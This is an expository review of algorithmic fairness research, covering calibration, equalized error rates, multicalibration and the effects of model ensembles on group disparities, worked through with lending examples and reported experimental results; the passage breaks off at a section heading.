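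*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) argues that a difference between groups in the scores given to people with the same outcome need not be a sign of discrimination. In its example, a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on ten days in one city and a 0.2 chance on ten days in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, exactly as forecast. The dry days still had a higher forecast in the first city, although nobody could have picked them out in advance. The example explains how the gap arises, but it doesn't settle whether a lender should accept such a gap between social groups.

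### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

Pleiss and colleagues found that a lender can keep its scores calibrated and still equalize one measure of error between two groups. The measure could be how far good payers' scores fall below 1 on average, the average score of defaulters, or a weighted sum of the two. Their method picks random members of the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, the share of its members who repay. The scores stay calibrated because randomly chosen members repay at that same rate.

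Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B, and good payers average 0.7 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The lender gives a share a of group A the score 0.5, and needs

(1 − a) · 0.7 + a · 0.5 = 0.6

so a is one half. Half of group A now has a score that ignores everything in the file. Someone whose record justified a 0.9 has an even chance of receiving 0.5 instead, and so does someone whose record justified a 0.1. Nobody in group B gains, so this is levelling down. The other gap also widens. Calibration implies that defaulters averaged 0.30 in group A and 0.27 in group B before the change, and the average in group A is now 0.40.

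The method cannot help in the original lender example. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in a group that group's base rate, so group A's good payers must average at least 0.5 if the scores are calibrated. Group B's good payers average 0.356, so the lender would have to improve group B's scores before it could equalize the two averages. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no algorithm meeting the same two conditions can do better than this kind of randomization, and the result unsettled them enough to question whether the two goals should be pursued together.

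### Two replies to the impossibility

The theorems rule out exact equality, but a lender may accept small gaps. Jiang and Dobriban designed a post-processing method that limits the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision together. Like Hardt and colleagues, they look for the best pair of error rates within each group's convex hull. Precision complicates the search because it is a ratio, so a limit on differences in precision is not linear. They therefore fix a target precision and require every group to be close to it, which makes the limit linear. They then solve the problem for many targets and keep the best solution.

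They tested the method on two groups in COMPAS, the criminal justice records that Cruz and Hardt rejected, and on five groups in census income data. They allowed a gap of up to five percentage points on each measure and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Percentage points | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Census income, before | Census income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68 | 61 | 79 | 69 |
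| Gap in approval rates | 28 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap in precision | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Gap in false omission rates | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

All four gaps ended at or near the limit, but accuracy fell by seven to ten points. Little of that loss was due to the method, because even a rule chosen with knowledge of the test outcomes reached only 62% and 69% accuracy. When Xian and Zhao's method was set to equalize only the error rates on the census data, it kept accuracy at 78% but widened the precision gap from 23 points to 33.

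The last row of the table shows differences in the false omission rate, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The method did not limit these differences, and they grew sharply. A possible reason, based on Chouldechova's identity, is that all the limited gaps shrink if the lender approves hardly anyone. With base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and a precision of 0.6 in both, cutting the true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.1 reduces the gap in false positive rates from 35 points to 5. The gap in approval rates also falls to 5 points. The lender then meets all four limits while refusing 90% of the applicants who would have repaid. Of those it refuses, 49% would have repaid in group A and 19% in group B.

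When Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in false omission rates, precision and true positive rates to ten points each, accuracy on the census data fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates reached 57 points. Accepting approximate fairness therefore makes the criteria easier to satisfy together, but with base rates this far apart, satisfying them can still remove most of the model's usefulness.

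Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question a different assumption of the theorems, that base rates are fixed. People who know that an institution will classify them may change what they do, and the institution can influence them through the stakes, meaning the size of the fine, benefit or penalty that follows a decision. In their model, the institution first equalizes error rates with randomized post-processing, then sets the stakes separately for each group so that equal shares of both groups choose to comply. Precision is then equal too, because the groups have the same base rates and error rates.

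The drawback is a new inequality, since two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because of their group. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income. They also show that equal stakes are sometimes but not always compatible with the other criteria. Their result is a proof about a model of behaviour. It applies where people can choose the outcome, as with paying taxes or obeying a regulation, and is much less useful to a hospital predicting who will fall ill.

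### Calibration in many groups at once

Calibration within two large groups is a weak guarantee. A lender could give every applicant in group B a score of 0.2, the group's base rate. The scores would be perfectly calibrated in group B, but at a threshold of 0.5 none of its 200 good payers would get a loan. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worry that this can happen without malice if a developer puts most of the modelling effort into the group where more money is at stake.

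Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration at once in many groups that may overlap. The groups could be all those that a combination of four recorded attributes picks out, such as women under 30 who rent and are self-employed. For each group S and each score v, the condition is

| average outcome among members of S with score v − v | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The formal definition excuses a small share of each group, because some scores will have too few people to check. The list of groups also has to stop somewhere. One could always define a group as "everyone the model got wrong", and calibration in groups like that would require perfect foresight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore protect only groups that a reasonably simple rule can identify from the data.

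The algorithm starts from an existing model's scores, or from a score of 0.5 for everyone, and sorts the scores into narrow bands.

1. For each group and each band, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
2. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the scores in that group and band by the difference.
3. Check every group again, because the shift has moved people into other bands and some of them belong to other groups.
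4. Stop when no sufficiently large group and band has a gap.

It is not obvious that this process ends, since repairing one group could damage another indefinitely. The proof that it does rests on squared error, the average of (outcome − score)². If the lender shifts a person's score s by d, and the outcome is y, the squared error falls by

(y − s)² − (y − s − d)² = 2d(y − s) − d²

Among the people whose scores shift (the patch), y − s averages d, because d is the observed rate minus the average score. Their squared error therefore falls by an average of 2d² − d² = d². If the patch covers a share w of the population, overall squared error falls by w · d².

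If a group makes up a fifth of the population and has an average score of 0.30 but an observed rate of 0.40, raising its scores by 0.10 lowers squared error by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. A lender that starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. Because squared error cannot fall below zero, the lender could make at most 125 corrections of this size.

Multicalibration is attractive mainly because each of its patches improves the scores, whereas using different thresholds on calibrated scores usually adds errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any model can be turned into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is lower or almost the same, and that if the process changes the scores a lot, it also makes them more accurate.

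However, a lower squared error does not always mean fewer wrong decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, raising scores from 0.30 to 0.40 changes nobody's loan decision. Multicalibration also does not aim at equal error rates. The impossibility theorems apply even to the ideal score, which is multicalibrated for every possible group.

Multicalibration can narrow a gap in error rates when the original scores don't reflect useful information about a group. Suppose that half of the 240 people in group B who scored 0.4 have held the same job for five years, and that 72 of those 120 repay, compared with 24 of the other 120. The scores are calibrated for group B as a whole but not for these two subgroups, so the algorithm changes them to 0.6 and 0.2. With the threshold still at 0.5, the lender now also approves the 120 people who score 0.6. Group B's true positive rate rises from 16% to 52%,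 still 12 points below group A's, and overall accuracy rises from 78.2% to 79.4%. To close the rest of the gap by lowering group B's threshold, the lender would have to approve the 120 people who score 0.2 as well, and accuracy would fall to 75.8%, the same as after the original threshold correction.

Multicalibration requires the applicants' files as well as their scores, because the files are needed to work out who belongs to which subgroup. It also requires records of past outcomes, and if those records are wrong, it fits the scores to those errors.

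### One score for many later constraints

After a lender has trained its model, a regulator may ask for a different fairness criterion, a smaller gap, or protection for another group. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) showed in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* that one suitably multicalibrated score can be lightly corrected to meet each of these requirements.

Their method also handles overlapping groups. Group thresholds of the usual sort assume that each person belongs to one group. With ten overlapping groups, a lender might need a separate threshold for each of up to 1,024 combinations. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that ten numbers are enough, one for each group. To limit gaps in false positive rates, the best threshold for applicant x normally has the form

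threshold = (1 + a)/(2 + a), where a = Σ λ_g · (g(x) − β_g)

Here g(x) is 1 if the applicant belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, β_g is the share of all defaulters who belong to the group, and λ_g is the group's number. If every λ_g is zero, the threshold is 0.5 for everyone. A positive λ_g raises the threshold for the group's members, and someone in several groups faces the combined effect. The threshold is 0.6 when a is 0.5 and about 0.33 when a is −0.5.

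To find the numbers, the algorithm applies the current thresholds, estimates each group's false positive rate, and raises or lowers the group's number in response. It repeats this many times, and for each decision the final rule uses the thresholds from a randomly chosen round. The algorithm can estimate the rates from calibrated scores, without new records of who repaid. Among 240 applicants with a score of 0.4, for example, the lender can expect 144 defaults. This works only if the scores are accurate for the people whom each threshold separates, so the method requires calibration in many groups and not just overall.

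Hardt and colleagues' theorem requires the ideal score, which nobody has. Globus-Harris and colleagues replace this requirement with a condition that developers can aim for. If the score is multicalibrated to within α for the protected groups, for a chosen class of competing models, and for certain combinations of these, the corrected decisions are nearly as accurate as those of the best fair model in that class. The bound on the excess error rate is 4√α + 5α, so α must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. Even an α of 0.0001 allows about four extra errors per hundred decisions.

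The small experiment used census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups by sex and race. It limited the gap in false positive rates to 0.01, and the algorithm reached 0.0098 with an error rate of 19.9%. Two details weaken this as evidence for multicalibration. The scores came from ordinary gradient-boosted trees and had not been multicalibrated, so the experiment tested the later correction but not the benefit of a multicalibrated score. The definition of the gap also gives small groups little weight. If a group's actual negatives make up 2% of the population, its false positive rate could differ from the average by 50 percentage points and still count as a gap of 0.01.

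### When the extra step helps

A model that already predicts well may not need a multicalibration algorithm. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this. It used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as Black women or married people over 60. It compared ordinary training alone with training followed by either a multicalibration algorithm (the original or a newer one) or standard recalibration, which does not use group membership. Isotonic regression, for example, is a standard recalibration method that replaces each score with an observed rate without reversing the order of any two people.

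On the tabular data, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models. They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst-off group, roughly the average distance between its members' scores and the observed rates. These are the results for a medical survey, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
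|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.084 (86.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.097 (86.3%) |
| Decision tree | 0.166 (85.0%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.186 (83.8%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 (85.7%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.218 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

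The three models at the top were already well calibrated, and the algorithm did not improve their worst group. The three at the bottom were poorly calibrated and improved a good deal, though for naive Bayes the much simpler isotonic regression did almost as well. The algorithm's figures are the same in every row, probably because it did best when it received all the training data, in which case the original model would contribute nothing.

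Results were similar on three other tabular datasets, where the gains for well-calibrated models were at most 0.01. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.07. Hansen and colleagues suggest that these gains were larger because ordinary training had left more error to correct.

Large models for text and images benefited more. In a further 1,700 runs, the original algorithm improved the worst group's calibration in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For one that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression brought it down to 0.032.

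Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason why ordinary training can be enough. If a network is miscalibrated for some group that a small network can identify, adding the small network to it can produce a slightly larger network with lower squared error. Error cannot keep falling by a worthwhile amount each time the network grows, so for all but a limited number of sizes, the best network of a given size has no large miscalibration of this kind left to correct. The proof assumes that training finds the best network and does not cover how much data that takes. The researchers warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free".

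### Live tests at Meta

The most extensive use of multicalibration in practice is at Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that does not require developers to list the groups. Developers instead name the features that matter, such as age and country. The algorithm then trains a set of small decision trees on those features and the current score to find where the score is wrong. It adds the correction, feeds the new score back in, and repeats until the results on separate data stop improving.

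Meta tested MCGrad on 27 models that were already serving users. Each had previously been recalibrated with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. In randomized comparisons on live traffic, the version with MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those. On a second platform, Meta evaluated 120 models without a live comparison, and overall calibration error fell for 86% of them.

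These are good results for prediction, but they contain almost no information about fairness. Each model's developers chose the performance metric used to decide its live test, and Tax and colleagues report no results by demographic group for any live model. An algorithm that improves a model's average performance may help every group or mainly the largest one.

Some of the gain probably came from extra modelling rather than calibration itself. The area under the precision–recall curve, which rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for one model, depends only on how a model ranks people. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking unchanged, so it could not have produced this gain. MCGrad can change the ranking because it learns from the features again. On one public dataset, it ran for 35 rounds, with up to 94 trees in each, on top of a simple logistic regression. This is post-processing in that the original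 model stays unchanged, but it is close to training a second model.

The evidence on groups comes from 11 public datasets, all with logistic regression as the starting model. For demographic groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the worst group's miscalibration by an average of 54%, compared with 36% for the original multicalibration algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression. It was the best method on five of the datasets, even though, unlike some of the other methods, it was not given the list of groups.

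Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression often does about as well as multicalibration and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The studies are hard to compare directly. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the worst group's error, while Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, which gives more weight to large groups. Hansen and colleagues' tabular tests also used datasets of at most about 200,000 records, while Tax and colleagues used datasets of up to 3.2 million.

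Neither study measured gaps in true or false positive rates, so the tests on demographic groups don't show whether people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in each group. The tests are relevant to fairness if the concern is that a model systematically underrates some people.

### How much data the groups need

A patch lowers squared error only if the gap it corrects is real. In a small sample, an observed rate of 0.40 may be luck, and shifting the scores towards it makes them worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that their algorithm works on new people if the number of past records is of the order of

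log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

where γ is the size of the smallest group as a share of the population. Adding groups is cheap, since squaring their number only doubles the requirement. Halving the smallest group size multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45. These are guarantees for the worst case, and in practice fewer records may do.

Hansen and colleagues excluded groups that made up less than 0.5% of a dataset, because the algorithms tend to fit noise in very small groups. That cut-off is still low for a small lender. In a dataset of 10,000 records, a group of 0.5% has 50 people, or an average of five in each of ten score bands.

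Correction usually requires records that the model was not trained on. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that it leaves no gaps there to correct, even though gaps appear with new people. Setting records aside for multicalibration therefore leaves fewer for training. On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the best calibration for the worst group when they held back 40% of the records, but accuracy was highest when they held back 10%, about two percentage points above its level at 40%. Using the same records for training and correction seldom helped, and on a dataset of credit card defaults it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

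The results from Meta's public tests also varied with the amount of data. When Tax and colleagues checked many automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced the worst miscalibration by 93% on a census dataset of 3.2 million records, by 4% on the credit card data, which had 30,000 records, and by 2.8% on a medical survey of 11,079 people. There was little sign of miscalibration on the medical survey to begin with.

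## Does averaging several models make their outputs fairer?

Developers usually build ensembles to make predictions more accurate, not fairer, but averaging also changes how errors are distributed across groups, even without a fairness constraint. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether it makes the outputs fairer.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a lender trains M models on the same records from different random starting points. Each model's score for an applicant is too high or too low by some amount. Let b be the average error across a group, which is the same for every model. The rest of the error varies between applicants and models with variance σ². Its correlation between any two models is ρ, which is positive if they tend to misjudge the same applicants. The average of M such errors contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by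 M², so

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

average squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the last term shrinks as the lender adds models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) give an equivalent formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. They found that averaging a language model's repeated answers to estimation problems cut the error by only about 6%, because the answers shared most of their error.

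Suppose that, on average, every model scores group A correctly and group B 0.05 too low. In both groups, σ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.2. The typical error in this table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Models averaged | Average error, group A | Average error, group B | Typical error, group A | Typical error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.060 | 0.078 |
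| 20 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| No limit | 0 | −0.05 | 0.045 | 0.067 |

Averaging makes the scores more accurate for both groups, but the five-point gap remains however large the ensemble is. Group A also gains more, since its typical error falls by 55%, compared with 40% for group B.

Chen and colleagues divide an error gap into noise, statistical bias and variance, which leads to a similar prediction. Averaging mainly reduces variance, so its effect on the gap depends on which group has more variance. Suppose noise and bias make the error rate five points higher in group B than in group A. If variance adds another three points to group B's error rate, removing it cuts the gap from eight points to five. If variance adds the three points to group A's error rate instead, it offsets part of the gap, and removing it widens the gap from two points to five.

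Decisions can diverge even more than scores. Suppose the models vote on each applicant and, within each group, each model independently approves any good payer with the same probability. The table shows the resulting true positive rates for two starting points.

| Models voting | Groups A and B, starting at 90% and 60% | Gap (points) | Groups A and B, starting at 60% and 40% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
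| 1 | 90%, 60% | 30 | 60%, 40% | 20 |
| 7 | 100%, 71% | 29 | 71%, 29% | 42 |
| 17 | 100%, 80% | 20 | 80%, 20% | 60 |
| No limit | 100%, 100% | 0 | 100%, 0% | 100 |

A majority vote gives each person the decision that most of the models would make. This helps a badly served group if the models are usually right about its members, and harms it if they are usually wrong. In practice the effects are smaller, because models make correlated errors and every group includes some people most models get right and some they get wrong. Averaging scores can give a different result from voting, because one model's extreme score can outweigh several scores close to the decision threshold.

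### Gains for the worst-served classes

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) report the most optimistic results in *FAIR-Ensemble*. They trained sets of 20 image-recognition networks with the same design, settings and training data, varying only the random elements of training. They compared the ten classes of object that a single network recognised best with the ten it recognised worst. For the ResNet18 network design on the CIFAR100 image collection, averaging raised accuracy from 49.7% to 59.1% on the worst ten classes and from 92.0% to 94.2% on the best ten. Overall accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising slowly in ensembles of up to 50.

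Ko and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the networks. On average, two of the ResNet18 networks disagreed on 40% of the images in the worst classes and 8% of those in the best. Averaging could not have helped if all the networks had failed on the same images. Changing only the order of the training images produced about as much variation as changing every random element at once.

Some of the gain may come from how the classes were chosen. A class can be among a single network's worst ten partly through bad luck, and an average of 20 networks would then do better on it anyway.

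That problem does not affect their test on the CelebA photographs, because they chose the group in advance. The networks had to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up less than 1% of the photographs. Ensembling raised accuracy for blond men from 9.4% to 21.8% and overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. Blond men gained far more, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five of them.

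### Gains for the advantaged group

Schweighofer and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and formed ensembles of ten. They tested 15 combinations of a prediction task and a grouping by age, gender or race, using two collections of face photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and one of chest X-rays. Ensembling improved accuracy, or the equivalent measure for the X-rays, every time, but the gaps between groups widened in some cases and narrowed in others. Some of the results for the face photographs are below, in percentage points.

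| Prediction and grouping | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, by gender (FairFace) | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Age, by race (FairFace) | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Gender, by age (FairFace) | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Race, by age (UTKFace) | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Race, by gender (UTKFace) | +2.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The top row concerns networks that judged whether a person was at least 40. A single network's rate of positive predictions already differed by 17.3 points between men and women, and averaging widened that gap by 2.2 points. The true positive rate rose for men, who already had the higher rate, and stayed the same for women. Women benefited mainly through fewer false positives, which also lowered their share of positive predictions. On the chest X-rays, all the changes were below one point.

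Schweighofer and colleagues call this unequal gain the disparate benefits effect. Accuracy rose significantly for both groups in every task, and no group's true positive rate fell significantly, so the effect is not levelling down. A developer who cares most about the worst-off group would therefore prefer the ensemble, while one who cares about the gap might not. Larger networks made the effect stronger, and mixing networks of different sizes did not prevent it. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the ensemble's scores could offset much of the added gap.

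Their explanation is that the members of an ensemble disagree more about some groups than others. They measure this with predictive diversity. For one person, if model n gives the true outcome the probability pₙ, it is

diversity = log(average of pₙ) − average of log(pₙ)

If two models both give the true outcome a probability of 0.7, the diversity is zero. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.5, the average is still 0.7 but the diversity is 0.04. The average diversity over a group shows how much the group could gain from an ensemble. The groups differed substantially in diversity in the tasks where benefits were unequal, but hardly at all where benefits were equal.

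To test the explanation, Schweighofer and colleagues created artificial groups from pictures of T-shirts and shirts. Each example in the disadvantaged group was one picture shown twice, while each example in the advantaged group was two different pictures of the same type of garment, so different networks could learn to rely on different pictures. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but nearly all the benefit went to the advantaged group, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

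In a second version, each example in the disadvantaged group had one picture and a patch of random noise. For the advantaged group, the researchers gradually increased the diversity by blending more of a second picture into the noise.

| Share of the second picture in the blend | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
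| 0.4 | +2.5 | +3.7 |
| 1 | +3.0 | +5.5 |

This is good evidence that ensembles can benefit groups unequally, and that the effect grows with the difference between the groups. It is weaker evidence that diversity alone is responsible, because a second picture also gives the networks more information, and single networks already did better on the group with the second picture.

### Rare groups and hard groups

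A model can serve a group badly because it saw few examples of it or because the group is harder to classify. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) varied these two causes separately in artificial data by changing the share of men and women in the training set and flipping some of the women's labels to make women harder to classify. In one case, men made up 20% of the data and 40% of the women's labels were wrong. Averaging 20 networks instead of using one raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 1.9 points to almost zero. In the artificial data, accuracy rose for both groups and the gap narrowed whatever the mix of rarity and difficulty.

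Equal numbers of men and women were the best training mix only when both were equally hard to classify. Otherwise, including more of the harder group raised overall accuracy and reduced the gap. On CelebA, where men were harder to classify, the best mix was 80% men. Compared with an even split, this mix reduced the accuracy gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 points. Averaging several models then raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, which narrowed the gap by a further 0.8 points. Here, changing the training data reduced the gap about four times as much as averaging did.

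On chest X-rays, averaging too many networks could reverse the accuracy gap between men and women. When men made up 40% of the training data, a single network was less accurate for women, but each additional network improved accuracy more for women than for men. The gap was smallest with three networks. As more were added, the ensemble became more accurate for women than for men.

### How far the findings conflict

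Claucich and colleagues measured gaps in accuracy, while Schweighofer and colleagues measured gaps in positive predictions and error rates. These gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of each group are actual positives, and averaging several models has the following effects.

| | Group A, one model | Group A, ensemble | Group B, one model | Group B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
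| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| Positive decisions | 45% | 47% | 40% | 35% |

The gap in accuracy falls from 5 points to 2, but the gap in true positive rates rises from 10 points to 14, and the gap in positive decisions rises from 5 to 12. This resembles the age result on FairFace, where women also gained mainly through fewer false positives. A lender with an ensemble like this could report that fairness had improved or worsened, depending on which gap it used, and group B's good payers would be no more likely to get a loan.

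The definition of a group explains some of the rest. Most of Ko and colleagues' groups were types of object they chose because a network recognised them badly. People who share a gender or a race are usually more varied, and a network may already classify most of them well. However, this cannot explain the result for blond men. Averaging more than doubled the true positive rate for men, which is the quantity that matters for equal opportunity.

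The proposed mechanisms are compatible, since Ko et al. and Schweighofer et al. both found that a group gains from an ensemble when the models in it disagree about that group. Disagreement was highest in the object classes with the lowest accuracy, but among the artificial clothing groups it was higher in the better-served group. Neither pattern is a general rule, so a developer has to measure the gaps between groups in the population concerned, before and after averaging.

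### Which models to combine

Many ensembles used on tables of personal records consist of decision trees or a mixture of simple models. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) examined 168 of them, collected mostly from the data science website Kaggle, for four datasets. No single type was consistently fair, and small design choices could affect fairness considerably.

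One such choice is the depth of the trees, which limits how many features each tree can use. In data on *Titanic* passengers, sex was the most informative feature for predicting survival. An ensemble with trees only two levels deep relied heavily on it and had larger gaps between men and women than similar ensembles with deeper trees.

The way the members' outputs are combined also matters. One ensemble for predicting high incomes contained a decision tree and three other models. The tree gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, so it could dominate the average. If the other three models give someone a score of 0.4 and the tree gives 1, the average is 0.55 and the prediction is positive, although three of the four models predict a negative. Averaging the scores produced a 14-point gap between men and women in positive predictions, compared with seven points when each model had one vote. Accuracy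 was 83% with averaging and 81% with voting. For some other ensembles, averaging was the fairer method.

Fair members can also form an unfair ensemble. In a group of nine models for German credit records, women received positive predictions 20 percentage points less often than men. Two of the models were fair on their own, yet removing them reduced the gap to 15 points. A model's effect on the ensemble's fairness depends on whose predictions it changes, and testing the model alone does not show this.

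These results are better evidence that an ensemble's design affects its fairness than that any particular design is fair, because the ensembles from Kaggle differed in many ways at once. Two of the datasets also had 1,000 records or fewer, and their fairness measures varied considerably with the random split between training and test data.

### When equally good models disagree about a person

Disagreement between models also affects individuals. If a lender could have trained many equally accurate models, and half of them would approve an applicant, researchers call the decision arbitrary because it depends on which model the lender happened to train.

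Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regression models on random resamples of COMPAS, the criminal justice records, to predict who would reoffend. For one person, all 100 gave the same prediction. For another, they split almost evenly. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues use self-consistency, the probability that two models trained in the same way agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict a negative outcome and B₁ a positive one,

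self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The score for agreement between models is 1 when they all agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, predictions for about half the people scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. Scores were almost the same for both racial groups. But in an older set of census income data, the models agreed less about men than about women.

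A majority vote does not solve the problem when 101 models split 51 to 50 on someone. Cooper and colleagues therefore let their ensemble abstain when self-consistency was below a chosen level, 0.75 in their examples. At that level, at least 87 of 101 models have to agree before the ensemble makes a prediction. They also tried using an ensemble as each voting member, which made the members agree more often, so the system abstained less. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points.

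| Dataset and groups | Measure | Average over single models | Vote of single models | Vote of ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | True positive rate | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants | True positive rate | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white people | False positive rate | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Cooper and colleagues found similarly small gaps in all but two of their tasks, one of which used the census income data. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these datasets came from variance. Each group's error rate varied widely from model to model, so a researcher who trained only a few models could find a large gap by chance.

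The table also shows that most of this apparent fairness did not come from the ensembles. The gaps were already small when the researchers averaged each group's error rate over many single models, and voting widened the gap for mortgages. Suppose one model has a true positive rate ten points higher for men and another has one eight points higher for women. The average gap is one point, but a lender that uses only one of these models exposes its applicants to a gap of eight or ten points. An ensemble helps because it gives the lender one system whose gap is reliably close to the average.

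The finding does not extend to every dataset. Chance variation is unlikely to explain the large gaps between racial groups in Cruz and Hardt's income experiments, because the training data contained hundreds of thousands of records. Cooper and colleagues also compared only two groups at a time, and Cruz and Hardt's gap was much larger with four groups.

The gaps they report for the ensembles also exclude everyone for whom the ensemble abstained. On COMPAS, a vote of random forests would have abstained for almost half the people. In the census income data, the error rate among those excluded was close to 40%, compared with 17% for a single random forest on everyone, and the ensemble abstained more often for men. Abstaining avoids many wrong predictions, but someone still has to decide these cases, and the published gaps don't measure how fair those decisions are.

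Good group statistics do not rule out arbitrariness either. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a set of models can be equally accurate overall and in each group, yet for every person, at least two of the models disagree. For example, if 20 models each misjudge 5% of every group, and no two misjudge the same person, every applicant gets a wrong decision from exactly one model.

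Correcting models for fairness can make them disagree more about individuals. In a test on student performance, Long and colleagues applied a fairness correction to random forests that had mostly agreed. Afterwards, the models split almost evenly on about 20% of students. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, a later version of the work, reports that the people most often affected had received the same decision from every model before the correction. One cause is that a fairness constraint can rule out the single best threshold and leave two equally good ones on either side of it. People who score between those two are approved under one and refused under the other.

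Long and colleagues proved that averaging makes the probability of conflicting decisions between ensembles fall exponentially as the ensembles grow. They also report that averaging corrected models preserved their accuracy and group fairness. But models can agree and still be wrong. If every model in an ensemble scores group B five points too low, a larger ensemble repeats that error more consistently.

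## Can an ensemble recover the accuracy a fairness constraint costs?

In the original lender example, equalizing the true positive rates added 48 errors. An ensemble may reduce that number by ranking applicants better, so that the lender approves fewer defaulters for each additional good payer. Suppose averaging several models leaves group A's scores unchanged but sorts group B as follows.

| Risk score | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
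|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 48 |
| 0.09 | 760 | 72 |

With a threshold of 0.3 for group B, the lender approves 240 people in the group, of whom 128 repay. The true positive rate is still 64% in both groups, but with the single model the lender had to approve 280 people to reach it. The lender therefore makes 40 fewer errors.

| Overall accuracy | No constraint | Equal true positive rates |
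|---|---|---|
| Single model | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Ensemble | 79.0% | 77.8% |

The fairness constraint lowered the single model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the ensemble recovers two of them. But the same ensemble would be 1.2 points more accurate without the constraint. A lender should compare the fair ensemble with its old model to see whether it is worse off than before, and with the unconstrained ensemble to see how much accuracy it loses to the constraint.

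Researchers have tried three ways of combining an ensemble with a fairness constraint: setting a separate threshold for each group on the averaged score, applying the constraint to each member before taking a vote, and mixing an accurate model with a fairer one.

### Group thresholds on the averaged score

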